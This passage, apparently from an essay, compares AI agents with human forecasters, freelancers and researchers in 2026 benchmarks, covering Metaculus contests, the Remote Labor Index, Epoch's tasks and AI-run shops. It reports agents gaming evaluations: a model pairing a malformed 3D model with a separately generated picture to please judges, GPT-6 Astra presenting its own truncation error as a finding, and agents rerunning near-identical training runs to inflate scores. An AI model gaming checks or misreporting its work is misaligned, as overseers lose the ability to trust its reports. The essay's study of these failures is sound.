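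A program can also be exploitable even when a particular observer can't improve any of its moves. An amateur without a computer usually can't suggest a better move than Stockfish's, but a stronger engine might. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a game in which Leela beat Stockfish. Stockfish's evaluation of its own position became unfavorable several moves too late, even though it searched hundreds of millions of positions.

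Whether an observer can name a better policy also depends on the program's opponent. Against Lisý and Bowling's simple opponent, even someone who knows nothing about poker strategy could improve Slumbot's results by telling it to fold every hand. Against the other programs in the 2016 competition, folding every hand would have made its results much worse. Similarly, the Go adversary can beat KataGo but loses to most amateurs. KataGo's excellent record before the attack came from games against opponents who almost never built a ring, so it didn't measure how KataGo would do against one that always tried to.

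## Forecasts and actions of AI agents in 2026

KataGo plays a game with exact rules, but companies now sell AI agents for work without such rules, such as predicting elections or animating advertisements. Few tests directly measure whether people could improve on what these agents do. Most compare the agents' forecasts with those of professional forecasters, or their finished work with that of paid freelancers and staff.

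### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds contests between professional forecasters and bots, which are programs that use language models to research and answer questions. In spring 2026, the bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. A team of ten professionals answered 99 of them, and the bots could not see their forecasts. For the bot team, the organizers chose the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so bots could not earn a place through lucky guesses on the shared ones. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

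On a yes-or-no question, the bots score 100 × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. For example, if the bots gave 60% to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 50%, the bots gain about 18 points.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the bots trailed the professionals by an average of 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. Trailing by 20 points is like giving 41% to outcomes that the professionals give 50%, and trailing by 0.26 is like giving those outcomes 49.9%. Luck doesn't explain the 2025 gap, for which Metaculus calculated a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 29 points, but it could easily explain the summer 2026 gap. Wilson's p-value of 0.935 for that gap implies a margin of error of about six points either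 way, so either team might be several points better.

The bots came this close only when their forecasts were pooled. In spring, the best single bot trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. Adding weaker bots widened the gap, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest trailed by 12.08 points. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

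ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), gives similar results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters by July 2026. However, the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

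### Why equal accuracy is not efficiency

Suppose two events both happen. The bots gave them chances of 80% and 50%, and the professionals gave them 50% and 80%. The teams have the same total score, but someone who averaged their forecasts would have given both events 65% and beaten each team by 2.7 points per question.

Averaging improves the score for any two forecasters who are equally accurate by this score and sometimes disagree. The logarithm's curve bends downward, so ln((p + q)/2) is greater than the average of ln p and ln q unless p and q are equal. So if the bots were exactly as accurate as the professionals, they wouldn't be epistemically efficient relative to anyone who had read the professionals' forecasts. To be efficient, they would have to be more accurate than the professionals wherever the two disagreed. The gain from averaging may be small, though. The spread of scores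 in spring 2026 suggests a gain of less than one point per question.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested combinations of human and AI forecasts in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024). GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate when they saw the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. Those models are now very old. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment still argues for combining people with AI, but the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

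A more recent test uses market prices. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price from a prediction market. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably did better. Anyone who saw the price could have improved most of these forecasts by using it instead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting.

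A forecast that copied the market price would be accurate but add no information. *Beyond Brier* proposes measuring separately how much a forecast improves predictions that already use the price. The same method could test whether an AI is efficient relative to professionals, by checking whether their forecasts improve predictions that already use the AI's. Such tests need a lot of data. When the researchers split the questions in half, one measure of individual forecasters' contributions had a reliability of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for ordinary accuracy scores.

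An observer can correct some of a bot's errors without any human forecast. If events that the bot gives a 90% chance happen only 80% of the time, the observer can lower those forecasts to 80%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that such simple recalibration improved bots' accuracy, so their errors were partly predictable.

### Turning forecasts into bets

Prophet Arena, developed at the University of Chicago, measures both the accuracy of models' forecasts and the returns from betting on them. In an example from the university's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI*, OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto's soccer team a 30% chance of winning when the market price implied 11%. Toronto won, and the bet paid about nine times the stake. One win is weak evidence that the model's estimate was better, because a win was only 2.7 times as likely under the model's estimate as under the market's.

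A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still profit by trading on its forecasts. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, the market prices it at 50% and a model forecasts 95%. The market's average squared error is 0.25 and the model's is 0.36. But the model's forecast is correctly above the market price, so buying a $1 contract for 50 cents earns an average of 10 cents.

The model could still lose nearly everything by betting too much. If its 95% estimate were correct, staking 90% of its money each time would maximize long-run growth. At that stake, six wins and four losses would leave it with less than 0.5% of its money. Someone who knew the true odds would stake 20% each time and gain 22% from the same results. Returns therefore depend on the size and direction of the model's errors and on the rule for choosing stakes. Prophet Arena applies a betting rule to the forecasts, so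 its returns show how useful the forecasts are, but not whether a model would bet sensibly by itself. A bettor also chooses from a short list of possible actions, while an agent doing a client's project has to come up with its own.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

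In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from this gain that Fable 5.2 could handle previously impossible tasks.

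Better models were only part of the reason for the improvement by July. The Center for AI Safety noticed that agents overrated their own work and rarely examined it critically. It added a second agent that opened the files, compared them with the client's instructions and sent the work back for revision, which improved the results. Having the work checked before delivery was therefore a better policy than the one the agents followed alone, and the testers had named it.

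When an agent fails a project, an observer could probably have named a better policy, since a freelancer produced something better from the same instructions. But the failure doesn't prove this, because the freelancer's method may require skills the agent lacks, such as operating 3D software. A client may also see that an animation is clumsy without knowing how to improve it.

The agent may also have been pursuing a goal other than satisfying the client. On a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model and an attractive picture that it had made separately with an image generator. That is a poor way to design a bathroom, but it could please a judge who doesn't open the 3D model. An automated judge that the testers tried would have passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%.

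Scale AI, which helped develop the test, found at the test's launch that 35.7% of failed submissions were incomplete or malformed, including truncated videos and empty folders. Any observer could have named a better plan for those agents, such as opening the folder to check it before submitting.

### Mistakes that Epoch's staff could name

Epoch AI, a research group, grades models on tasks from its own work, using the standards it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met those standards on any task. Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

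In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. The inclusion argument holds only if the agent judges plans at least as well as the observer does, and a model that prefers its own inferior work might reject a better plan even after someone shows it one.

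*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake in an earlier round of tests that staff could easily have corrected. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so they returned no answer in 22% of the runs. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. GPT-6 Astra could have raised the limit, which would have served the purpose of the experiment better. In this case, the agent was not instrumentally efficient relative to Epoch's staff.

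In the same round, Fable 5.1 put so much information into a chart that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. But Fable 5.1 had become reliable enough at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it.

### Research with a measurable goal

Agents have come closer to efficiency where they can measure their own progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes and tried to improve its scores on public safety tests.

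Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. Starting from the researchers' ideas instead of their own did not improve the agents' results. This is close to a direct test of instrumental efficiency, because the researchers proposed policies that were then tested. But someone with more time might have had a better idea.

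In another experiment, researchers already knew a better method than the ones the agents invented. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a way of improving a language model's training, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip. They compared the results with a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper. Sol's method achieved 15% of that technique's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's method achieved no gain.

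Both agents also reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a higher score, deliberately exploiting the optimizer's curse. This was a sensible way to get a high reported score, but a bad way to find a better training method.

### Shops run by AI

Running a shop tests estimates and actions together, because the manager has to predict demand and then choose what to stock and what to charge. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Anthropic's report *Project Vend* describes a customer who offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold cola for $3 beside a refrigerator where employees could get the same drink free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out.

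The customer had already stated the price, so Claude could have made $85 on the soft drinks without a better forecast. Customers could therefore name better policies, and they told Claude about them. After Anthropic switched to newer models and made the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, the shop lost money much less often.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and operates a simulated vending machine for a year. In November 2025, the best model finished with about $5,500, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. The company's staff had an advantage over the agent because they knew how the simulated customers and suppliers behaved. Both shop tests used models much weaker than Fable 5.2.

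In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers about upcoming local park and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of business students. Fable 5.2 put the chance of success at 20% to 40%, but Mollick stopped the experiment before the business opened, so the forecast and the plan were never tested.

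### Whether forecasting is really ahead

Bots caught up with professional forecasters, while the best agent still failed most freelance projects. Scoring explains part of this difference. Metaculus averages scores, so one very good forecast can make up for several slightly worse ones. The Remote Labor Index marks each project as a pass or a failure, so an excellent floor plan can't make up for a bad animation.

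Counted the second way, Metaculus's spring results put the bots at least level with the professionals on 36% of the questions, since the professionals outscored them on the other 64%. Fable 5.2 did at least as well as the freelancer on 41.3% of projects. On this scale, AI forecasting no longer looks far ahead of AI project work. The comparison is rough, because ten pooled professionals are harder to match than one freelancer, and luck decides many individual forecasts.

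Pass-or-fail scoring also makes the pace of improvement hard to judge. Suppose each project has 20 requirements, the agent must meet all of them to pass, and it has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance rose only from about 83% to about 96%, the share of projects it passes would rise from 2.5% to 41.3%.

Agents might also fail at projects because projects take longer than forecasts, giving errors more time to build up. The July results on the Remote Labor Index count against this explanation. Success did not fall as the time a person needed rose. The Center for AI Safety found that agents could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Agents can also sometimes complete long tasks. Claude, with guidance from Levent Alpöge, found the computer-checked proof of the Riemann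 hypothesis.

Missing context probably explains some of the failures. Epoch's employees know what their colleagues like and can ask questions, while a model has to infer those preferences from examples. But better instructions would not fix everything. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a notoriously hard literature course from 1941 into something fun and engaging. It produced an accurate but joyless website with tests and then, when Mollick complained, a childish game about ringing bells. Each correction took the AI only minutes, but Mollick had to point out the problems. He could not always tell whether the cause was a difference in taste, an unclear request or a weakness in the AI.

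Difficulty with planning may explain some of what remains. The models that relied on first attempts and old ideas at Epoch may not have considered enough plans, although Gemini 3.1 Pro can outscore conventional planners when someone lists every action and its effects. Agents also have trouble carrying out plans they already know. Owen and Bye gave their research task to newer models that had apparently memorized the published technique, but the models still did not match its results. Fable 5.1 began to implement the technique, got several bad results and gave up.
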